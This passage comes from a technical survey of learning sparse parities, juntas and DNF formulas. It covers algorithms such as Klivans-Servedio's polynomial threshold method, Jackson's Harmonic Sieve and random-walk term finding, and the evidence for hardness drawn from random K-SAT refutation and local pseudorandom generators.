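Both exponents are proportional to k. A common conjecture is that no algorithm learns sparse parities at a constant noise rate in time n^o(k). An algorithm running in time n^√k would refute the conjecture, but one that only lowered the constant in the exponent, for example to n^(0.1k), would not. The conjecture is meant for k much smaller than n, because for large k BKW already runs in time n^o(k). Theorists use this assumed difficulty to show that other learning algorithms are close to optimal, as Koehler and Wu (2025) do in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's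 Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis*.

### Juntas under the uniform distribution

When learning k-juntas, all the labels are correct, and the target can be any function of its k relevant variables, including one that combines a parity with other functions. Once the learner knows which variables are relevant, it can read off the function's value for each of their 2^k settings from enough examples. The hard part is finding the variables. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003), in *Learning Juntas*, call this problem "the single most important open question in uniform distribution learning".

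A method for finding one relevant variable is enough to learn the whole junta. The learner fixes that variable to 0 and then to 1, using only the examples that match, and looks for a relevant variable in each of the two simpler functions. It repeats this until every remaining function is constant. The repetition multiplies the running time by at most a polynomial in 2^k.

Mossel and colleagues look for the first variable in two ways:

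- **Correlations.** The learner estimates the function's Fourier coefficient for every set of at most t variables. If the coefficient of a set is not zero, all the variables in it are relevant, because an irrelevant variable would make the average cancel. This takes about n^t steps.
- **Equations.** The learner tries to write the function as a polynomial modulo 2 of degree at most d. Gaussian elimination on products of variables does this in about n^(ωd) steps. Here ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which was known in 2003 to be below 2.376.

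Either method can fail on its own. The function x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ (mod 2) is the parity of x₃, x₄ and x₅, flipped when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Its correlation with every single variable and every pair is 0, so the first method has to examine sets of three. But it has degree 2 as a polynomial modulo 2, so the second method finds it with d = 2. The AND of k variables has degree k modulo 2, but each of its variables has a nonzero correlation with the labels.

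The main theorem is that no function is difficult for both methods. Suppose first that a function of k variables is balanced, meaning it equals 1 on exactly half of all inputs, and that its Fourier coefficients are 0 for all sets of fewer than t variables. In ±1 notation, multiplying the function by the parity of all k variables swaps the coefficient of each set with that of its complement, because xᵢ · xᵢ = 1. The product therefore has no nonzero coefficients for sets of more than k − t variables, so its degree is at most k − t, both as a real polynomial and modulo 2. In 0–1 notation, the multiplication adds x₁ + … + xₖ modulo 2, which has degree 1. So the original function also has degree at most k − t modulo 2, unless it is the parity of all k variables or its negation, which have degree 1.

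If the function is unbalanced and not constant, it must have a nonzero coefficient on some nonempty set of at most 2k/3 variables. To see why, let c be the function's average in ±1 notation, and suppose all coefficients on nonempty sets smaller than t are 0. Multiplying the function by the full parity x₁x₂⋯xₖ gives c · x₁x₂⋯xₖ plus a remainder of degree at most k − t. The remainder takes only the values 1 ± c and −1 ± c, and its sign is the sign of the whole product. A cubic polynomial can map 1 ± c to 1 and −1 ± c to −1, so this product can be written as a polynomial of degree at most 3(k − t). Since the product contains the term c · x₁x₂⋯xₖ, which has degree k, 3(k − t) ≥ k, and so t is at most 2k/3.

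The function that equals 1 exactly when x₂ differs from both x₁ and x₃ reaches this limit. It equals 1 on a quarter of all inputs. No single one of its three variables is correlated with it, but the parity of each pair is.

The best choice of t makes the two methods equally expensive, so that t = ω(k − t). With ω = 2.376 this gives t = 0.704k and a running time of about

n^(0.704k),

times a polynomial in n and 2^k. Before this, the best bound was n^(k − Ω(√k)), by Mansour, which is still n^k to leading order.

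Gregory Valiant improved the first method by using his algorithm for noisy sparse parities. If a junta has a nonzero correlation with some parity, its labels are like noisy labels of that parity or its negation, so the search takes about n^(ωt/3) steps instead of n^t. The two methods now take about equal time at t = 3k/4, which gives a running time below n^(0.6k). According to Servedio, this was still the fastest known algorithm in 2025.

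If the labels of the junta are wrong at random, the method based on equations no longer works. Valiant gets n^(0.8k) in this case through a reduction to noisy parities, which also applies to DNF formulas. The best general bounds under the uniform distribution, with a constant noise rate where there is noise, are:

| Target | Correct labels | Randomly wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of any size | polynomial in n | 2^O(n/log n) |
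| Parity of k variables | polynomial in n | n^(0.8k) |
| Any function of k variables | n^(0.6k) | n^(0.8k) |

Most juntas can be learned much faster than these bounds. If the function on the k variables is chosen at random, each of them is very likely to have a nonzero correlation with the labels, so a learner can find the relevant variables by estimating each variable's correlation. For k = 20, fewer than 2% of functions have even one variable with correlation 0. The same method learns all monotone juntas, because every relevant variable of a monotone function has a positive correlation with it. In both cases the running time is polynomial in n and 2^k.

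The uniform distribution is an unusually difficult case. Suppose each variable is independently 1 with its own probability. Mossel and colleagues show that for almost every choice of these probabilities, every relevant variable of every junta is correlated with the labels. The exact cancellations that hide relevant variables occur only for exceptional choices, such as setting all the probabilities to 1/2.

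### From juntas to DNF formulas

Brute force takes n^k time, which is polynomial for any constant k. The open question is whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn functions whose number of relevant variables, k, grows with n, however slowly. Mossel and colleagues explain that under the uniform distribution, this is equivalent to asking whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn DNF formulas whose number of terms grows with n.

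A k-junta can be written as a DNF formula with at most 2^k terms, one for each setting of the relevant variables that makes it true. A learner for DNF formulas with s terms can therefore learn juntas of log₂ s variables, which grows with s.

The other direction works because long terms are rarely true on uniformly random inputs. In a DNF formula with k terms, any term with more than log₂(k/ε) literals is true with probability less than ε/k. Deleting all such terms changes the formula's value on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The remaining terms contain at most k · log₂(k/ε) variables in total, so the formula is close to a junta of that size. For 10 terms and ε = 0.01, the junta has at most about 100 variables, even if the original formula has a million. For constant ε, this bound grows slightly faster than the number of terms, so if k grows slowly enough, the junta is small enough for the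 assumed learner.

A learner for polynomial-size DNF formulas has to handle even larger juntas, because a formula with n terms can express any function of log₂ n variables, including every parity of that many. No algorithm can therefore learn polynomial-size DNF formulas from uniformly random examples in polynomial time unless it can also learn juntas of log n variables. Servedio calls this the junta barrier. The best known running time for learning such juntas is about n^(0.6 log n).

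## The best known algorithms for DNF formulas of polynomial size

Juntas of log n variables are only one kind of function that a DNF formula with n terms can express. Its terms can also be long, and together they can involve every variable. No known algorithm learns DNF formulas of polynomial size in polynomial time from random examples, even under the uniform distribution and with correct labels. For s terms over n variables, the best known running times are:

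| Distribution | Random examples only | With membership queries |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 2^O(n^(1/3) · log s · log n) | no better in general when s is large |
| Uniform | n^O(log(s/ε)) | polynomial in n, s and 1/ε |

Alman and colleagues' algorithm for k-term DNFs improves on the result in the first row if the learner can make queries and the formula has fewer than about n^(2/3) terms, ignoring logarithmic factors.

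### Why the earlier methods fail

Elimination can learn a single term because every positive example makes that term true. With several terms, a positive example's label doesn't identify which of them it makes true. The formula (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃) equals 1 on the inputs 110, 111, 001 and 011. No literal is true on all four, so elimination deletes every literal. If 110 and 111 were known to satisfy the same term, elimination on those two inputs would recover x₁ ∧ x₂. But there are 10^40 ways to assign 20 positive examples to 100 terms, which is too many to try.

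The method for k-DNFs, which treats every possible term as a new variable, works only if the terms are short, because 100 variables give about 5 × 10^47 terms of all lengths. Rewriting the formula as a CNF doesn't help either, because each clause takes one literal from every term and so has as many literals as the formula has terms.

### Terms as polynomials

The fastest known distribution-free algorithm, which Klivans and Servedio (2004) give in *Learning DNF in Time 2^Õ(n^(1/3))*, learns a polynomial threshold function instead of searching for the formula's terms. Such a function equals 1 when a polynomial in the variables reaches a threshold. If the polynomial has degree d, the function is a halfspace over products of at most d variables, so linear programming can learn it under any distribution in time n^O(d). The running time therefore depends on the lowest degree that can represent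 a DNF formula.

In an OR of 100 variables, let u be the fraction of the variables that are 0. The OR equals 0 when u = 1, and otherwise u is at most 0.99. A single OR is already a halfspace, but the gap between 0.99 and 1 is too small to separate the two cases once many such functions are added together. A simple way to widen the gap is to raise u to a power. The 69th power is 1 at u = 1 and at most 1/2 everywhere else, so this method needs degree 69 to make the value at u = 1 at least twice every other value.

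A Chebyshev polynomial does better with degree 10. Applied to 1.01u, it stays between −1 and 1 for every u up to 0.99 and is about 2.18 at u = 1. A Chebyshev polynomial of degree d has slope d² at the right end of the interval where it stays between −1 and 1, and the slope increases beyond that point. Going past the end by 1/t therefore adds at least d²/t to its value. If t is the number of variables in the OR, degree √t is enough to add at least 1.

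The same polynomial works for a term of t literals if u is the fraction of its literals that are true. For a formula with s terms of at most t literals each, Klivans and Servedio raise each term's polynomial to the power log₂(2s), rounded up, and add the results. If every term is false, each contributes at most 1, so the total is at most s. If some term is true, it contributes at least 2s and the others contribute at least −1 each, so the total is at least s + 1. The formula is therefore true exactly when the total exceeds s + ½.

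The degree is about √t · log s. For 100 terms of 100 literals it is 80, compared with 459 for plain powers of u. Since t is at most n, this already gives a running time of 2^Õ(√n) for polynomial-size formulas. Bshouty and then Tarui and Tsukiji had reached the same running time by other methods in the 1990s.

### From √n to n^(1/3)

To lower the degree further, Klivans and Servedio first remove the long terms. If p terms have at least t literals each, they contain at least pt literals in total, so some variable occurs in at least pt/n of them. They branch on that variable. One of its two values, called the helpful value here, makes at least half of those terms false. Each helpful value thus removes at least a fraction t/(2n) of the long terms, and after about (2n/t) ln s helpful values none are left.

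The result is a decision tree with a DNF formula of short terms at the end of each branch. A branch can still be very long, because the unhelpful values may remove few long terms. But the tree is equivalent to a decision list whose conditions mention only the helpful values. At each branching, the list puts all the rules for the helpful value first. An input that satisfies none of them must have the unhelpful value, so the later rules can omit that condition.

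Each rule now has a condition with about (2n/t) ln s literals and an output given by a polynomial of degree about √t · log s. Multiplying the two polynomials adds their degrees. The products can then be summed, with much larger weights for earlier rules, so that the first rule that applies determines the sign of the total. Ignoring constants, the final degree is

(n/t + √t) · log s,

which is smallest at about t = n^(2/3), where both parts are n^(1/3). The agnostic learners for conjunctions arrive at the exponent 1/3 through the same kind of balance.

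Linear programming then takes 2^O(n^(1/3) · log s · log n) steps. This is an improvement only for very large n. With 1,000 variables and 1,000 terms, the exponent is about 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 before constants, which is no better than storing the values of all 2^1000 inputs. With a million variables and a million terms, the exponent is about 40,000, compared with 400,000 for the older bound. The algorithm also tolerates random label noise and works with statistical queries, because halfspaces have learners with both properties.

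Polynomials of much lower degree cannot represent all DNF formulas. Klivans and Servedio reproduce a proof from Minsky and Papert's 1968 book *Perceptrons* about a formula with m terms, each an AND of 4m² variables that appear in no other term. For m = 2, there are two terms of 16 variables. Suppose a polynomial of degree d has the right sign on every input. Permuting the variables within a term does not change the formula, so averaging the polynomial over all such permutations gives another one that works. It depends only on how many variables are true in each term, a₁ and a₂. Now let a₁ = 16 − (v − 1)² and a₂ = 16 − (v − 3)²:

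| v | a₁ | a₂ | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 15 | 0 |

The polynomial changes sign four times as v varies, so its degree in v is at least 4. That degree is also at most 2d, because a₁ and a₂ are quadratic in v, so d must be at least 2. With m terms there are 2m sign changes, which gives d ≥ m. Since n = 4m³, d is at least about 0.63 · n^(1/3), so any substantially faster algorithm needs a different representation.

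### Short terms under the uniform distribution

Under the uniform distribution, a learner can ignore long terms, as in the reduction from DNF formulas to juntas. Dropping every term with at least log₂(2s/ε) literals from a formula with s terms changes its value on at most a fraction ε/2 of inputs. For 100 variables, 100 terms and ε = 0.05, the learner needs to consider only terms of up to 11 literals.

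The learner can then run the elimination algorithm for k-DNFs on the short terms. Leaving out the long terms adds errors only on the few positive inputs where none of the target's short terms is true. The algorithm takes time n^O(log(s/ε)), a bound Verbeurgt achieved in 1990 with a learner for disjunctions that, like Winnow, needs few examples when most variables are irrelevant. In the example there are about 3 × 10^17 short terms, far fewer than 5 × 10^47 but still too many to list.

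Verbeurgt's algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time when s is polynomial in n and ε is constant. Jackson and Servedio (2006) state in *On Learning Random DNF Formulas Under the Uniform Distribution* that no faster algorithm was known even for monotone formulas of arbitrary polynomial size.

### The statistical query bound

For learners that rely on statistical queries, n^O(log n) is essentially the best possible. DNF formulas of polynomial size include all parities of log₂ n variables, and there are n^Ω(log n) of these. Blum and colleagues use the same argument as for parities of any size to show, without any unproven assumption, that a learner needs n^Ω(log n) queries to do even slightly better than guessing.

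Parities of 10 out of 1,000 variables have DNF formulas with only 512 terms, but learning them with a tolerance of 0.001 takes about 2.6 × 10^17 statistical queries.

This bound rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that works by averaging over examples. It doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination, which learns parities but doesn't extend to DNF formulas in general. A parity of two or more variables isn't monotone, so the bound leaves open whether an efficient SQ learner exists for monotone DNF formulas under the uniform distribution.

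The bound also concerns the hardest formulas in the class, and typical ones may be much easier. Jackson and Servedio study random monotone formulas with t terms of about log₂ t variables each. Their algorithm first finds which pairs of variables share a term, then reconstructs each term as a set of variables in which every pair shares a term. It learns nearly all such formulas in polynomial time if t is at most n^(2−γ) for some constant γ > 0. With many more terms, almost every pair shares a term, so the pairs no longer identify the terms. If the literals are negated at random, the method works for up to n^(3/2−γ) terms, but it cannot reach arbitrarily small error.

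### A parity correlated with every formula

Parities are behind the lower bound, but they are also useful for learning, because every DNF formula with few terms is noticeably correlated with at least one parity. In ±1 notation, where −1 stands for 1, the function

(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)/4 = (1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂)/4

equals 1 when the term x₁ ∧ x₂ is true and 0 otherwise. In the same way, any term with k literals is an average of the 2^k parities of its variables, each with a plus or minus sign.

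Let P be the probability that a given term of the target is true. The target is −1 whenever the term is true, so its correlation with the term's 0–1 function is −P. This correlation is also the average of the target's correlations with the 2^k parities over subsets of the term's k variables, each taken with a plus or minus sign, so at least one of them is P or more in absolute value.

If half of the inputs are positive, one of the s terms is true with probability at least 1/(2s). If the proportion of positive inputs is far from half, the target is correlated with a constant function, which is the parity of the empty set. In every case, some parity has a correlation of at least 1/(2s + 1) with the target. For 100 terms, this parity or its negation matches the target on at least 50.2% of inputs. The argument does not depend on the distribution being uniform, so it also holds after the inputs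 have been reweighted.

### The Harmonic Sieve

Blum and colleagues used this kind of correlation, together with membership queries, to predict any DNF formula slightly better than guessing under the uniform distribution. Jackson then combined it with boosting in an algorithm called the Harmonic Sieve, which reaches any desired accuracy in time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε:

1. Give all inputs equal weight.
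2. Use queries to find a parity that is correlated with the target under the current weights.
3. Increase the weight of inputs on which the parities found so far do badly, and return to step 2.
4. After enough rounds, output a weighted vote of the parities.

Step 2 uses a search procedure by Kushilevitz and Mansour. Suppose first that all weights are equal. The learner groups the parities by which of the first j variables they contain, and estimates the total squared correlation of each group. For the group whose parities contain exactly the subset A of those j variables, it queries pairs of inputs that agree on the last n − j variables and are independently random on the first j. It multiplies the two labels in each pair by the values of the parity of A on both inputs, and averages these products to estimate the total.

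If the total is below 1/(2s + 1)², no parity in the group has a large enough correlation, so the learner discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group according to whether the next variable is included. By Parseval's identity, the totals at each level sum to 1, so the learner keeps at most (2s + 1)² groups per level. For 100 terms, that is about 40,000 groups, regardless of the number of variables. Random examples cannot replace these queries, because two random inputs almost never agree on a long list of variables.

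After the first round, the learner searches for parities correlated with the target multiplied by the weights. It can calculate the weight of any input it queries, since the weight depends on the input's label and the parities already found. But its estimates of these correlations become unreliable if a few inputs have very large weights, so the algorithm needs a boosting method that keeps all weights below a polynomial in 1/ε.

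The final hypothesis is a vote of parities, so this is improper learning. Jackson's original algorithm had a high polynomial running time, which several authors have since reduced. Feldman's algorithm in *On Attribute Efficient and Non-Adaptive Learning of Parities and DNF Expressions* uses about s⁴/ε queries and n · s⁴/ε steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and can choose all its queries before seeing any replies. *Learning DNF Expressions from Fourier Spectrum* gives a simpler way to combine the correlations. The method builds a function with values between −1 and 1 that approximately matches the target's large Fourier coefficients on small sets of variables, which is enough to approximate the target.

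### Noisy parities in place of queries

Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) proved in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* that a fast algorithm for sparse parities with noisy labels could replace the queries. If a DNF formula has correlation c with a parity, its labels agree with that parity on a fraction (1 + c)/2 of inputs, so they look like labels of the parity with noise rate (1 − c)/2. But the disagreements depend on the input, and the formula may be just as strongly correlated with other parities, so a learner designed for random noise could fail.

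Feldman and colleagues therefore transform the examples in two ways:

- **Adding pairs.** The learner adds two inputs modulo 2 and multiplies their labels in ±1 notation. This squares every correlation. A correlation of 0.1 becomes 0.01, while one of 0.001 becomes 0.000001, so the small ones nearly vanish.
- **Random flips.** The learner picks a random set R of variables. For each example it tosses a coin, and on heads it flips both the label and all the variables in R. A parity that shares an odd number of variables with R keeps its correlation, and every other parity's correlation becomes 0.

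Each random set removes about half of the parities. After several sets, there is a small chance that only one parity with a large correlation is left. The examples are then almost indistinguishable from those of a single parity with random noise, so the noisy-parity learner can find that parity. Repeating the process enough times makes success likely. Boosting then combines the resulting weak hypotheses into an accurate one, as in the Harmonic Sieve.

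The hidden parity has only about log(s/ε) variables. They all come from a term that is true with probability at least about 1/(2s) under the current weights, and such a term cannot be long because boosting keeps the weights small. However, the noise rate is very close to one half, and the gap shrinks polynomially in ε/s. A polynomial-time algorithm for parities of k = O(log n) variables at this noise rate would learn polynomial-size DNF formulas from uniformly random examples. Gregory Valiant's n^(0.8k) algorithm tolerates this much noise, but takes quasi-polynomial time when k is around log n.

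The same transformations show that, under the uniform distribution, parities with errors in any pattern are not much harder to learn than parities with random errors. Combining this result with the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman gave the first nontrivial agnostic learner for parities.

### Finding a term with random walks

Queries may help much less under other distributions. Jackson and Servedio note that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning DNF formulas under arbitrary distributions is essentially as hard with queries as without them. Roughly, the distribution can produce only inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which the learner cannot forge. If the target equals 1 on every input with an invalid signature, the learner gains nothing by querying inputs of its own.

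Finding even one term of the formula is difficult in this setting, although it is easy for monotone formulas. For a monotone formula, the learner takes a positive example and changes 1s to 0s one at a time, keeping each change if the formula's value stays 1. The variables still 1 at the end are exactly those of some term. When the formula has negated literals, flipping a variable can make other terms true, as in Blum and Rudich's algorithm, and if there are many terms, this can hide all the literals of the term the learner is looking for.

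*DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) gives the first quasi-polynomial algorithm for listing candidate terms of an unknown DNF formula under arbitrary distributions. For a target with s terms over n variables, the algorithm uses random examples and membership queries to output a list of at most (ns)^O(log(ns)) terms, which contains a term of the target with probability at least 99%. Its running time is similar, apart from the time needed to find a positive example.

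The algorithm builds on a method by De and colleagues for learners that receive uniformly random positive inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 variables and the learner draws 20 such inputs. If they all make the same term true, the literals they share are almost certainly the literals of that term. Any other variable has the same value in all 20 inputs with probability 2^(−19), so the chance that even one does is below 0.2%. In effect, this is the elimination algorithm applied to one term. If the formula has s terms, all 20 inputs make a common term true with probability at least s^(−20), so the learner repeats the draw enough times to make this likely and lists the candidate terms it finds. For n variables, it needs about 2 log₂ n inputs per draw and a quasi-polynomial number of repetitions.

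Under an arbitrary distribution, the positive examples may be far from uniform. Alman and colleagues therefore let the learner generate its own positive inputs with a random walk. The walk starts from a positive example, repeatedly picks a random variable, and flips it if a query shows that the formula's value would stay 1. If the walk stayed within the inputs that make one term true, it would quickly randomize the variables outside that term.

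In practice the walk may move to inputs where only other terms are true. For instance, it might start at a point between two large regions, enter either with equal probability and then stay there for an exponentially long time. Among walks whose first step leads to a given region, the end point is then nearly uniform over that region, but across all walks it is not uniform over either region or over both together.

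The main theorem gives a similar result for every starting point. For a suitable length of walk, there is an event whose probability is at least inverse quasi-polynomial, and when it occurs, the end point is almost uniform over the inputs that satisfy one particular term. The learner cannot detect this event, so it runs enough groups of about log n walks that the event probably occurs for every walk in at least one group.

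To prove the theorem, Alman and colleagues start with one region per term. If few steps lead out of a region, a walk usually randomizes within it before leaving. If many steps lead to another region, the proof merges the two, since a walk moves easily between them. Each round of merging at least halves the number of regions that still need merging, so about log s rounds are enough. Merging one pair at a time could take s rounds, and the bound on the walk's length would then be exponential in s.

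The algorithm may find a term that isn't useful because it is almost never true under the distribution of the examples. In the construction with signatures, the term could detect only invalid signatures.

### Formulas with terms of equal length

Alman and colleagues use the term finder to learn DNF formulas whose terms all have the same number of literals. The algorithm works under any distribution in time quasi-polynomial in n and s and polynomial in 1/ε, and it outputs a DNF formula with O(s · log(1/ε)) terms. It also works if the term lengths differ by at most a power of log(ns).

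The learner starts with the list from the random walks and adds every term that differs from a listed one in only a few literals. It then tests each candidate by querying the target on random inputs that make the candidate true, and deletes the candidate if the target is 0 on any of them. The list stays short because the candidates and the target's terms all have the same length. If the target is 1 on most of the inputs that make a candidate true, one of the target's s terms must be true on at least a fraction 1/(2s) of them. That term can have at most log₂(2s) literals that the candidate lacks. Since their lengths are equal, the candidate also has at most log₂(2s) literals that the term lacks, so only quasi-polynomially many candidates can survive. Without the restriction on length, a candidate could be a term of the target plus any number of extra literals, which allows exponentially many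 candidates.

When the list stops growing, it may still lack a term that accounts for many positive examples. Such a term must differ from every listed term in many literals. The learner takes a positive example that makes the missing term true and tries to move it away from all the listed terms while keeping the missing term true. It first flips some variables at random. If the new input is still close to making many listed terms true, some literal occurs in a constant fraction of them, and the learner tries both possibilities for whether the missing term contains that literal. If the missing term contains it, the learner has found part of the term; otherwise, the learner can flip that variable, which moves the input further from all the listed terms that contain the literal. The learner needs to try only quasi-polynomially many combinations of guesses. Once the input is far from every listed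 term, the learner can use it to find a new term of the target. It repeats the process until the list covers nearly all the positive examples.

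## The evidence that DNF formulas of polynomial size are hard to learn

Theorists have shown that a polynomial-time algorithm for learning DNF formulas of polynomial size would also solve other problems that seem very hard, such as certifying that a random logical formula has no solution, or breaking encryption based on noisy linear equations. These results hold even for improper learners. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible, and each result depends on an assumption that could be wrong. In October 2026 the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which several related results had assumed, turned out to be false.

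### Why NP-hardness is not enough

If NP ≠ RP, no efficient algorithm can learn DNF formulas by outputting a DNF formula, even one polynomially larger than the target. The simplest proofs of this kind construct a graph coloring from the terms of the hypothesis, so they don't apply to improper learners, whose hypotheses need not have terms. In the proof for three-term formulas, for example, a program could predict every label by counting the 0s in the example, because each positive example contains one 0 and each negative example contains two.

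A proof that improper learning is hard must produce labels that no efficient algorithm can predict. The usual reductions from NP-hard problems compute the labels by a simple rule, so an efficient algorithm can predict them. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, doubt that anyone can base such a proof on P ≠ NP without a dramatic breakthrough in complexity theory.

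Researchers therefore start from problems that seem hard on random instances, whose randomness can make the labels unpredictable. Valiant's 1984 argument about ciphers already took this approach. Kearns and Valiant later showed that simpler classes are hard to learn, assuming that specific cryptographic problems, such as breaking RSA, are hard. Their results cover finite automata and general Boolean formulas, but not DNF formulas.

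### Learning and refutation

Suppose a learner for DNF formulas needs m examples to predict the label of a new one with probability at least 2/3. It can then help to tell whether the labels on a list of 10m inputs come from a DNF formula or from coin flips:

1. Train the learner on m examples drawn at random from the list.
2. Draw one more example and ask the learner for its label.
3. Answer "formula" if the prediction is right and "coin flips" if it is wrong.

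If the labels come from a formula, the learner is seeing ordinary examples drawn uniformly from the list, so its prediction is right with probability at least 2/3. If the labels are coin flips, the learner can only guess, unless it has already seen the new example. The new example is a repeat with probability at most 1/10, so the prediction is right with probability at most 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Repeating the test on more data separates the two cases.

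This procedure, from Vadhan's *On Learning versus Refutation* (2017), works whatever kind of hypothesis the learner uses. It is a form of refutation because it certifies, with a small chance of error, that no DNF formula of the given size fits the labels.

Vadhan also proved the converse, that an efficient refuter gives an efficient learner. Suppose a refuter takes N labeled inputs and outputs "coin flips" with probability at least 2/3 if the labels are random, and at most 1/3 if they come from a formula. Replacing the random labels with the formula's labels, one at a time, lowers the probability of this output by at least 1/3 in total, and so by an average of at least 1/(3N) per replacement.

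The learner uses this small effect to predict the label of a new input. It puts the input at a random position in the list with a guessed label, gives the inputs before it their correct labels, and labels those after it with coin flips. If the refuter outputs "coin flips", the learner reverses its guess; otherwise it keeps the guess. The prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(6N), and boosting turns this advantage into high accuracy.

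Learning DNF formulas and refuting random labels are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors. Secure encryption requires a stronger form of hardness, because it must be hard to break when the key and the messages are random. A distribution-free learner has to handle the worst target and distribution, so a class can be hard to learn without being useful for encryption. Vadhan suggests that this may be why refutation led to hardness results that earlier cryptographic arguments had not produced.

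### From random K-SAT to DNF formulas

A K-SAT formula is a CNF formula in which every clause has K literals on different variables. In a random K-SAT formula, each clause is chosen independently and uniformly from all such clauses. Any fixed assignment satisfies a random clause of three literals with probability 7/8. The expected number of satisfying assignments for a random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses is therefore 2^100 · (7/8)^1000 < 2^(−92), so the formula almost certainly has none.

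Refuting random K-SAT formulas is much harder than knowing how likely they are to be unsatisfiable. A refutation algorithm must report "unsatisfiable" for most random formulas but never for a satisfiable one. If the algorithm is randomized, it may make that error with small probability. The task gets easier as the number of clauses grows. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz report that the best algorithms at the time needed at least about n^(K/2) clauses. They assume that for every constant c, there is some K for which no polynomial-time algorithm can refute random K-SAT formulas with n^c clauses.

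Their argument turns a learner for DNF formulas into a refuter. In the explicit version that Vadhan gives, each example is a bundle of m clauses. To refute a formula F, toss a coin for each bundle:

- On heads, take the next m unused clauses of F and give the bundle the label 1.
- On tails, make up m random clauses and give the bundle the label 0.

We then test whether the learner can predict the labels. If F is random, the bundles taken from F have the same distribution as the made-up ones, so the labels are coin flips and no learner can predict them better than chance.

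If some assignment α satisfies F, it satisfies every bundle with label 1. It is unlikely to satisfy any of the others, because each made-up clause is false under α with probability 2^(−K), so α satisfies a made-up bundle of m clauses with probability (1 − 2^(−K))^m. If there are N examples and m = 2^K · ln(4N), this probability is at most 1/(4N). So with probability at least 3/4, α satisfies exactly the bundles with label 1.

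A DNF learner must be able to learn this rule. Each clause can be written as 2n bits, one for each literal, where a bit is 1 if the clause contains that literal. A clause is false under α exactly when it contains none of the n literals that α makes true. If α is 101, for example, those literals are x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃, and the clause is false when all three of their bits are 0. This condition is a single term of n negated bits. A bundle has label 0 when at least one of its m clauses is false, so swapping the labels makes the target a DNF formula with m terms. The person running the test doesn't need to know α, because the coin tosses supply the labels.

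For K = 3 and 10,000 examples, each bundle has 85 clauses, so the target has 85 terms. For K = 10, both numbers are 10,851. For any fixed K, the number of terms grows only in proportion to log n. The learner needs a polynomial number of examples, with an exponent that does not depend on K, so K can be chosen large enough that refuting formulas with that many clauses is still hard. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that, under their assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm learns DNF formulas with q(n) terms if q(n) grows faster than log n.

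Two standard arguments strengthen the result. Adding irrelevant variables makes a formula small compared with the number of variables, so for every constant ε > 0, even DNF formulas with at most n^ε literals in total are hard to learn. Boosting would turn any efficient weak learner into an accurate one, so for any constant c, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 − 1/n^c, which is only slightly better than random guessing.

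The same assumption also rules out an efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions, because such a learner would yield one for DNF formulas. Unlike the NP-hardness result for halfspaces, this result holds whatever hypotheses the learner outputs.

### How strong the K-SAT evidence is

The main support for the assumption is that known methods fail. Resolution is a simple proof system that can express the steps of a large family of SAT algorithms. For random K-SAT formulas with n^(K/2−ε) clauses, the shortest resolution proofs of unsatisfiability are exponentially long. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz also cite a lower bound for the sum-of-squares hierarchy.

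These lower bounds are some evidence of hardness, but similar ones hold for random systems of parity equations, which Gaussian elimination refutes quickly. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for refuting random sets of clauses.

A theorem of Håstad gives the assumption another kind of support. In a random K-SAT formula with many clauses, no assignment satisfies much more than a fraction 1 − 2^(−K) of the clauses. Håstad's theorem shows that if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas with this property. The assumption is stronger because it requires the problem to stay hard when the unsatisfiable formulas are random.

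Even if the assumption is true, this argument gives a lower bound far below the running time of the fastest known algorithm. The DNF formula in the reduction has more than 2^K terms, so with s terms, K is less than log₂ s. Vadhan notes that even if refuting random K-SAT requires n^Ω(K) clauses, the resulting lower bound for learning is at most quasi-polynomial, roughly n^(log s). The fastest known algorithm takes 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) time. The equivalence between learning and refutation has no such limit, so a different refutation problem could in principle give a stronger bound.

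### Local pseudorandom generators

In 2010, Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson showed that if two assumptions hold, juntas of log n variables are hard to learn, and therefore so are DNF formulas of polynomial size. One assumption is about local pseudorandom generators. The other is related to finding an unusually dense part hidden in a random hypergraph, which is a network whose edges can each join more than two points. Later researchers tried to use more widely studied assumptions.

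A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. It is local if each output bit depends on only a constant number k of seed bits. Goldreich's design chooses a random list of k seed positions for each output bit, then computes every output bit by applying the same fixed function P to the seed bits at its listed positions. The lists are public and only the seed is secret.

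In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) assume that for every constant c > 1, some local generator of this kind stretches n bits to n^c. One candidate for P, from Applebaum and Lovett, is the parity of some input bits plus the majority of the others, modulo 2. They conjecture that 10 bits in the parity and 73 in the majority are enough for a stretch of n². Most of Daniely and Vardi's results require only that some suitable P exists.

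The generator becomes a learning problem if each example is the list of positions for one output bit and the label is that bit. The learner trains on some of the outputs and predicts the rest. A good learner succeeds if the outputs come from the generator, but can do no better than chance if they are coin flips. A learner that needs fewer than n^c examples would therefore break the generator.

For a fixed seed, the label is a DNF formula with few terms if the input describes each position by a block of n bits, with a single 1 at the chosen position. Suppose the seed is 101, k = 2, and P is the parity of the two bits. The label is 1 in two cases:

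| Seed bits at the two positions | First position cannot be | Second position cannot be |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 0 | 2 | 1 or 3 |
| 0, then 1 | 1 or 3 | 2 |

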